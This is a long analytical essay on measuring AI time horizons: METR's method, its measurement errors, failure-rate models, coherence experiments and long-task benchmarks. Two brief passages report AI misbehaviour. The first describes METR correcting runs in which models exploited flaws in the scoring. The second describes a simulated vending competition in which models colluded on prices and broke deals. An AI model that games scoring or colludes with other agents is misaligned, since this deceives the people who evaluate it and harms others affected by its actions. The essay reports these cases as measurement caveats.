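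The coherence-limited share would then be too low for AI systems with short horizons and too high for those with long ones. As horizons grew, AI's potential would seem to rise more suddenly than it really did. Nobody has shown that Gemini 2.5 Flash made this mistake on the O*NET tasks, but the possibility is a good reason to doubt the finding that very few tasks take more than a week.

The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* describes a follow-up study of a million Claude conversations and a million transcripts from software that uses Claude. Claude again estimated how long a person would have needed. The larger sample should make the averages less noisy, but if Claude underestimates long tasks, more data won't correct that.

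### Timing people at work

METR measures how long most of the tasks in its AI tests take by paying experts to attempt them. This is better than asking for a guess, but the estimates for long tasks can still be too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an essay by someone who wrote one of the tasks, points out that the experts could give up if they were making no progress. METR also stopped most of them after about eight hours, and averaged only the times of successful attempts.

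Suppose three people would need 5, 7 and 15 hours for a task, and the third runs out of time. The recorded average includes only the two who finished, so it is 6 hours instead of 9. Time limits hardly affect the average for a half-hour task, because almost everyone who can do it will finish.

Timing people on every task would also be too expensive. Having three people attempt each of roughly 6,400 remote tasks would take about 200,000 hours, or a hundred working years, at the survey's average of 10.6 hours per task. A sample of 300 tasks would take fewer than 10,000 hours, which a well-funded study could afford.

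### How to build a better estimate

It makes sense to spend that effort on errors that all go in the same direction, because they distort the results most. The lognormal curve for the MIT survey puts 73% of tasks within eight hours. If workers' estimates were off by a typical factor of two in either direction, the errors would mostly cancel and that share would fall to about 70%. If every estimate were twice the true time, it would fall to 59%.

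In a better study, researchers would first write several instances of each O*NET task statement, including long ones with no three-page limit, and ask for times in working hours only. Where possible, they would take the times from timesheets, invoices or project records. Otherwise, they would time people or ask several workers about the same instance. They should also sample extra tasks that a model predicts will take more than a week, since a random sample would contain too few long tasks.

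A language model could then estimate the remaining tasks. Researchers would compare its estimates with the real times for half of the timed sample, and correct for any tendency to underestimate long tasks. They would use the other half only to test the corrected estimates, separately for tasks that take minutes, hours, days and weeks. The separate tests are needed because a model can rank tasks well, and so have a good overall correlation, while still estimating all the long ones at a fifth of their real length.

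The study should also keep the range of times for each task instead of choosing one number. If *w* is a task's weight and *p*(*H*) is the fraction of its instances that take no more than *H* hours, then

share = (sum of *w* × *p*(*H*)) ÷ (sum of *w*)

If a tenth of a task's instances take less than two hours, a tenth take more than twenty, and the times are lognormal, about 60% take eight hours or less. The task then counts for 0.6 of its weight. Using only the two-hour lower bound would count the whole task, and using only the twenty-hour upper bound would count none of it.

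### Signs of a bad estimate

Some checks need no new data. One is to ask the model how long it takes to help one student, and then to help students for a whole year. If the answers are similar, its estimates don't account for the unit. Another is to compare the estimates for jobs that share a task. O*NET lists nearly the same research-and-publishing statement for many kinds of university teacher. The times may differ somewhat between history and chemistry, but if the model gives 40 hours for one and 2,000 for the other, the estimates are probably based on different interpretations of the statement.

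Rounding can also cause problems. People and language models often answer "one day", so many tasks may have an estimate of exactly eight hours. Lowering the limit from eight hours to seven and a half would then exclude all of them. If that reduces the share of tasks that fit by ten percentage points, the result depends mostly on rounding.

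## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

By November 2026, the best systems had reached a METR time horizon of about a working week on software tasks that a computer can grade. Few tasks in O*NET resemble these, so an economic estimate needs a shorter horizon, and for some work a much shorter one.

### Tasks, people and runs

METR starts with a collection of tasks that software can score. Kwa and colleagues used the first collection, which had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a software developer a few seconds. It takes about an hour to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. Speeding up an existing tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30, without breaking it, takes eight hours.

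The people timed on the tasks are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is 4 hours rather than 4.7. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or more.

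The AI model works through software that lets it run commands and read the results over many steps. METR tests this setup on a few practice tasks, then has the AI attempt each real task six times (the original study used about eight). Staff look for runs in which the AI got its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those scores. METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, the AI succeeds when it does roughly as well as people do.

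### The success curve

METR then fits a curve to each AI's results. If *t* is a task's length in human time, the predicted probability of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because a task of length *h* gives a success probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the AI's results most probable, and gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others in the collection.

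Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

horizon at *q* = *h* × (1 ÷ *q* − 1)^(1 ÷ *β*)

At 80%, the bracket is 1 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or a quarter.

For example, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, were about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. These figures give a slope *β* of about 1.37, since 20 = 55 × 0.25^(1 ÷ *β*). The curve then predicts success on 91% of attempts at ten-minute tasks, 26% at two-hour tasks and 5% at eight-hour tasks.

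The formula also gives a 99% horizon of just under two minutes, but that figure is too unreliable to use. One of the original study's co-authors, writing for METR, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. Almost none of those tasks could be faulty. If scoring mistakes made 2% of them impossible, even a perfect AI would never reach 99%, and its measured horizon would be zero.

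*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary of results, not an explanation of how an AI's reasoning breaks down. A different curve, in which success decays exponentially with human time, gave similar model rankings and horizons. Which curve is right, and why success falls, matter more for very short and very long tasks than for the 50% point.

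### From an hour to 16 hours

In January 2026, METR replaced its collection with a larger one of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. The table gives 50% horizons on both collections, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | METR's first reading | First collection | Larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 60 min (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
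| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | 11 h 59 min (5.3 h to 66 h) |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the first collection is so wide that the central estimate is not very informative by itself. METR's co-author had no idea whether the true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half. The larger collection narrowed the interval because it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14, but most of that improvement was lost with the next model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) took the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as a sign of fast progress but did not believe the specific number, because the model could already do most of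 the tasks in the collection.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's collection had no task longer than 30 hours. To find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it had hardly any that were longer for the newest models.

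The measured speed of progress also depends on the tasks and the period. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of seven months (207 days) for 2019 to early 2025. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the first collection of tasks and 131 on the larger one. For models since 2024, it is 109 days on the first and 89 on the larger. Part of the speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the measured task lengths for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

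### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier tasks, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

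*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures come from The Information, a technology news outlet. METR's headline figures give the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so "a working week" probably means about 40 hours at a 50% success rate.

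That fits the earlier readings, since 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, becomes 40 hours in a little over six months. It is also faster than Cotra expected in January, when her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours and she gave only a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

Newsroom America mistakenly reports that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is close to the pace since 2023 on the larger collection. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

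In the new results, models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither result gives a horizon in hours, but they show that a model can have a 40-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers and still fail at much of what a researcher does in a week.

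Training probably explains part of this. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can tell success from failure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check. METR's tasks are marked automatically, so developers can train on tasks like them. METR's co-author sees this as a reason to expect such tests to overstate how well AI does at real work.

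### Whose forty hours

METR times people who are new to the project, whom it compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. A 40-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the AI runs for 40 hours, or that an employer can hand it an experienced employee's week of work.

Newcomers can take far longer on a task than experienced staff. Kwa and colleagues timed outside contractors and maintainers on a few real changes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AI succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's 40-hour task in between two and eight hours. The sample was small and came from one organisation, but most employees are more like the maintainers than the contractors. If the task lengths in the calculation come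 from experienced staff and the horizon comes from newcomers, the calculation will overstate what AI can do.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They have clear instructions and a definite finish, and none requires talking to a colleague. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, such as those where the situation changes during the work. It also did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when the scoring was automatic. Longer horizons are also harder to interpret. A person who works on a project for months talks to a manager along the way, and METR's co-author points out that a long horizon could mean AI can replace that person with the same feedback or without it. The tests of early 2026 included no such conversations, so they could not distinguish the two.

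### Other kinds of work

Horizons in other fields also tend to grow exponentially, but from very different starting points. In earlier models, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, partly because the models interpret images poorly. That ratio may well have changed, but if it still held in November 2026, a 40-hour horizon in programming would correspond to between 24 minutes and an hour of visual computer use. The same AI might then write an economics teacher a statistics program that would take a person a week, yet fail partway through copying marks into a university website, which would take a person an hour and a half.

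AI models also do worse on real office work than the headline horizon suggests. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

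*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons derived from benchmarks with horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google, using data the two companies have published about AI's success on that work. At an 80% success rate, Naam's benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, Naam derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmarks. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

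The benchmark figures in this comparison are unreliable, partly because Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours also looks too long beside a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, because METR's 50% horizons have usually been at least three times as long as its 80% ones. Even an 80% horizon of eight hours would be 40 times OpenAI's twelve minutes. A large gap is plausible, even if its exact size is not, because real requests are vaguer than METR's tasks, depend more on knowing the organisation, and may sometimes be impossible.

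### Errors in the measurement

Even for self-contained software tasks, the horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two, mainly because there are so few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 collection that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks whose contents are public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of machine learning problems, including one that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every time after Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this type of problem.

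Wrong task lengths cause a less obvious error. METR estimates that 80% of its guessed lengths are within a factor of four of the truth, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so the errors don't cancel out, and an AI that completes those tasks looks better than it is. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the lengths and used the resulting change in the horizon to work out what it would be with no error. This reduced the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%.

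METR averages only people's successful times, which has the opposite effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data taking failed attempts into account, which raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If both corrections applied in full to Claude Opus 4.6, they would nearly cancel, leaving a horizon of around 10 or 11 hours. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would matter more, since it could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

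The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that doubles every AI's horizon leaves the growth rate the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

### Errors from the curve

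The logistic curve can also distort the result. It predicts that a strong AI will almost never fail a very short task, but AI sometimes does. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR showed this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

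A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect until 3 March 2026. Its penalty on steep curves made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and raised 80% horizons, especially for older models. This is why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon in the worked example is a little over a third of its 50% horizon, although 80% horizons in the original study were between a quarter and a sixth of 50% horizons.

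METR also tried giving every AI the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative it tested, including the standard method. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over eight hours at 50% and about an hour and a half at 80%, a ratio of five. With the model's own slope, the ratio is ten. The shared slope is probably the better guide to how much shorter an 80% horizon should be than a 50% one.

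*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) questions a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then compared that with how long it takes a person. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

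In that range, a small improvement in ability produces a large increase in the horizon. If AI finds a 25-minute task about as hard as a 5-minute one, a system that learns to do the shorter task will soon do the longer one too. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted unseen results better than the shared-slope version, mainly for AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the curve's new horizon estimates for these systems fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

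They do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted each AI's ability directly, without converting it into human time, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. METR's chart may therefore measure general ability at software tasks more than time. That is a problem for the calculation here, which compares the horizon with task lengths in actual hours, though it would not matter to someone who only wants to know how fast AI is improving.

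The finding also makes long projections riskier. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks of up to 30 hours, and they see no reason why the relationship between task length and difficulty has to stay straight beyond that. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard for AI, the horizon could jump from a week to a month within a single model release. It could also stall while AI kept improving at its usual pace, if difficulty rose steeply over that range.

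### Which horizon to use

The 80% horizon is usually better than the 50% horizon for an economic estimate, because checking several days of work that is wrong half the time may cost more than the AI saves. The 50% horizon is useful as a high estimate, for work that is quick to check.

The table starts from the reading of about 40 hours in November 2026.

| Kind of work | Adjustment | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
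| Self-contained software or mathematics, easy to check | none | 40 hours |
| The same, where 80% of attempts must succeed | divide by 5 | 8 hours |
| Work timed on experienced staff, easy to check | divide by 5 to 18 | 2 to 8 hours |
| Visual computer use, easy to check | divide by 40 to 100 | 24 minutes to 1 hour |

Eight hours is a reasonable central figure for self-contained remote tasks, with a low case of 4 hours and a high case of 16 to allow for measurement error of a factor of two. It suits task lengths like those in the MIT survey, where each written assignment contained everything a worker needed to know. For lengths taken from timesheets or project records, the 50% figure is 2 to 8 hours, and dividing by five again gives roughly 25 minutes to an hour and a half at 80%. That range is still longer than the twelve minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data, so it is not especially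 pessimistic.

Applying the adjustments for context and visual work in full to the same task requires evidence, because METR measured them separately and they may overlap. The trend line is also a better source for the horizon than the current record-holding model. METR's co-author sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and the errors for individual models are much larger than that.

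Tasks that depend mostly on judgement need separate treatment. No one has measured a time horizon for deciding which research question is worth a year's work, or whether a struggling class should skip a topic. Dividing 40 hours by a guess would hide this lack of data. An estimate can instead leave these tasks out of the automatable share and report how much of the total weight they carry.

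## Whether AI fails more on longer tasks, and why

A time horizon is a useful cutoff only if AI fails more often as tasks get longer. For the calculation to be about coherence, the extra failures must also be caused by the length itself, not by harder work within the longer tasks. On software tasks, AI fails more often as they get longer, and controlled experiments show that lost coherence is part of the reason. On written office tasks, length seems to make little difference.

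### A constant failure rate

The simplest model comes from Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, it has a 64% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 51% chance of completing a three-hour task.

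In general, if *p* is the chance of getting through one hour, the chance of getting through *t* hours is *p*^*t*. The 50% horizon *h* is the length at which this chance equals one half, so *p* = 2^(−1 ÷ *h*), and therefore

success at length *t* = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an AI that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to produce two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right and the same chance with Tuesday's, it has only a 25% chance of getting both right. Ord compares *h* to the half-life of a radioactive atom, which is no more likely to decay in the next hour after lasting a year than it was at the start.

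Solving the formula for the length at which success equals *q* gives

horizon at *q* = *h* × ln(*q*) ÷ ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is then 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon 0.0145 times. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. When horizons were doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would have reached any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026, the lag would be just under two years.

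### How well the model fits

Ord fitted this curve to METR's results for six AI agents. Overall, it matched them about as well as METR's logistic curve did, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable number instead of two.

A stricter test of the constant-rate model is the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which should be a little under a third. Kwa and colleagues found a ratio between a sixth and a quarter. METR's corrected figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are close to the prediction, with an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 55 minutes. But when METR later fitted a single slope to all its AI systems, the ratio was a fifth, so AI probably fails more on short tasks, and less on very long ones, than a constant rate implies.

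In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, *k*, which allows the risk of failure to change during a task:

success at length *t* = 2^(−(*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is less than 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37. The table shows what the different curves imply for an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

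| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 25% |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 35% |
| METR's logistic curve, shared slope | 8 hours | 12 minutes | 36% |

The curves' 80% horizons are within about a factor of two of each other, but their 99% horizons differ by far more. The reanalysis found that the logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve. Ord thinks we can't tell from the data which of the two is right, and calls 99% horizons deeply uncertain. An employer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't get a usable task length from any of these curves.

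Other tests of AI agents also leave it unclear whether the failure rate stays constant over the course of a task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) ran ten models on tasks in four ranges of length. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%. The average success rate across all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 51% on long ones, a smaller drop than the one to about 34% that a constant failure rate would produce. On very long tasks, the average was 52%.

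### Why the curve can't show what happens during a task

A falling failure rate could mean that an AI that gets through the first hour has understood the task and is less likely to fail later. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of the tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. In the second hour, 24% of the remaining attempts fail, and in the third, 19%. The overall rate falls because most attempts at the hard tasks end early, even though the rate for each task stays the same.

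Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this explanation is always possible when the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for Claude Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish the two explanations. If an AI nearly always succeeds on some one-hour tasks and nearly always fails on others, the tasks must differ a lot.

Zhao found no evidence in METR's data on repeated attempts that the failure rate falls during a task. For most of the strongest models, the results suggest that it rises. In METR's larger collection, however, that finding disappears if the analysis includes only the tasks that METR timed people on. The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which can't be checked with METR's data because each task has only one length.

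### What self-correction would change

Ord took the good fit of a constant failure rate as a sign that AI agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The fit is weak evidence for this, because an agent that repairs most of its mistakes can also have a constant failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour of work. If it never repairs any, its half-life is 6.6 hours. If it repairs 80% of them, its chance of a fatal mistake falls to 2% per hour and its half-life rises to 34 hours, but its failure rate is still constant.

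Self-correction makes the failure rate rise or fall during a task only if mistakes get harder or easier to correct as the work goes on. A programmer who runs the whole program at the end may catch mistakes from the first day, which makes long tasks more likely to succeed than they would be at a constant failure rate. But mistakes are harder to undo once other work depends on them, which makes long tasks more likely to fail.

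People seem to succeed more often on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at repairing mistakes, although Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

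Kwa and colleagues read about thirty failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and a similar number by a later model. They found that models had become much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

### Three reasons for failing at long tasks

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, separate three causes of falling success rates on longer tasks. A longer task gives ordinary errors more chances to occur. It may also contain harder parts. The third cause is that earlier work may make later work harder, for example by filling the AI's context with irrelevant text or leaving faulty code behind. Only this third cause is a loss of quality over time, which is the strict meaning of a lack of coherence.

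Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make four repairs to a program and gets each one right 80% of the time when it does them separately. If the repairs don't affect one another, it should complete all four 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, ordinary errors can't explain the gap. They measure the gap as the natural logarithm of the expected rate divided by the observed one, here ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.4. A value of zero means the long task is no harder than its parts.

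This comparison requires measuring the parts separately. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computing tasks into segments and reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes a typical segment 88% of the time and all six segments 47% of the time. These figures can't show whether the failures are just ordinary errors adding up, because the 88% is an average calculated from the same long runs. The 47% would be close to 0.88⁶, or about 46%, even if the model got much worse with every segment.

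The cause of these failures matters a lot if an employer is willing to divide the task, but not otherwise. Suppose an AI fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It then has a 92% chance of completing each one-hour piece. If someone checks each piece and lets the AI retry once after a failure, the chance of finishing the whole task rises to about 95%. But if the AI fails because one of the eight hours requires an idea it can't come up with, dividing the task will show which hour that is without helping the AI complete it.

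### Tests that isolate coherence

The best way to isolate coherence is to make every step easy. The journalist Timothy B. Lee did this with long stories about people moving marbles between jars. In a typical step, someone puts four marbles in the blue jar or moves half of the blue jar's marbles to the purple one. The only challenge is keeping count over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve stories of up to 50 to 70 steps. Its successor o1, which reasons before it answers, lasted longer but had trouble at 250. If GPT-4o succeeded half the time at 60 steps, the constant-rate formula implies that it got 98.9% of steps right.

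Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a more controlled test. They gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

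To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. Even when the record contained no mistakes, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a longer record reduced accuracy by itself. The more mistakes the researchers added, the less accurate the models became. Having its own errors in the record apparently makes a model more likely to make new ones, and larger models were no less affected.

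Models that reason before answering did not have this problem with earlier mistakes. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. A small gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference on a long task. A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has the same chance of completing 693.

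Zhao tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Each step was a small calculation that used the previous answer and two numbers from lists in the prompt. The 24-step version of each problem was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that was allowed to reason, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the 24-step version, but in 573 of 800 at the 48-step version. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem continued to step 96.

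Much of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) for the first model. When Zhao gave that model the correct answer to step 24 and presented the rest as a new problem, its error rate fell back to roughly its rate on a short problem. The steps were identical, so this is good evidence that length itself can cause errors. But both models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and no job consists of these calculations.

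### Longer work in software

Programming tests show a similar loss in more realistic work. *ChainSWE* (2026) gives coding agents a series of bugs to fix in the same program. In one version, each bug starts from correct code. In another, the agent starts a new conversation for each bug but keeps working on the code it has already changed. Peng and colleagues report that the agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from correct code and 36.5% when building on their own changes.

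Of 663 failures on later bugs in a series, 318 were on bugs that the same agents had fixed when starting from correct code. Some of these failures may be bad luck, because an agent that can fix a bug half the time will sometimes succeed in one version and fail in the other. But luck can't explain the 22-point fall in the average. The agents' own earlier work had made the next bug harder to fix, and a long transcript wasn't the cause, because the conversation was new each time.

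*SWE-Milestone* (2026) compares agents that complete separate stages of a software project with agents that have to keep developing the same code. Peng and colleagues report scores of about 80% or more on the separate stages, but a best score of only 38% for continuous work. On one project, the same agent's score fell from 93.2% on separate stages to 21.1% on continuous work. Having to get several stages right lowers scores by itself, so these gaps overstate how much an agent's earlier work harms its later work.

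The newest models still do worse on longer sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code that runs as a 3D world in which one event has to cause the next. With 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, dropped by about as much. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much more slowly as sequences got longer when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents. A model's apparent coherence therefore depends partly on the software around it.

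### Running a business for a year

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has an AI agent run a simulated vending machine business. Setting a price or ordering stock is easy, but the agent has to keep doing these tasks sensibly for hundreds of simulated days. In the original version, the best models sometimes made more money than a person, but their results varied enormously between runs. After about 120 days, agents tended to check stock and email suppliers less often, although the work had not become harder. Giving them more memory made their results worse.

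This looks like a loss of coherence, but some failures had other causes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location when the real problem was how it managed stock, an error of judgment it could have made on the first day.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delays. A model's score is its average result over five runs. In a competitive version from August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals, then soon undercut it. A final balance depends on tactics like these as well as coherence, so a higher balance doesn't show that a model stays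 on track for longer.

*MerchantBench* has AI models and human players run an online shop for 365 simulated days. The results of an order often arrive long after the agent placed it, so the agent has to go back to earlier decisions. In 48 runs with eight models, even the best setup ended with only 27.3% of the human players' average net assets. Telling whether the models lost track or were just worse at business would require comparing their decisions in the first month with those in the last.

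### Are long tasks simply harder?

The success rates METR measures could fall as tasks get longer even if AI never lost track of anything. A task that takes an expert eight hours may take that long because it includes a difficult problem, and AI may fail at that problem whether it comes first or last. *Beyond pass@1* gives some evidence for this. One model, DeepSeek V3, failed early in 2% of short tasks but in 11% of very long ones. The paper's explanation is that errors lead to further errors. Harder tasks would explain the early failures at least as well, and so would the early part of a long task being longer, which gives the model more time to fail.

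Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, which is also evidence against length being the main cause of failure. If AI failed at a constant rate per minute, it would have fifteen times as many chances to fail on the longer task.

Adam Scholl goes further and doubts that time is a sensible measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to develop information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail through the Northwest Passage, but it would be strange to conclude that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a dictator to end a war are all difficult, but in different ways that don't convert into hours. Scholl also notes that nobody would explain Isaac Newton's unusual productivity by saying that he had a long time horizon.

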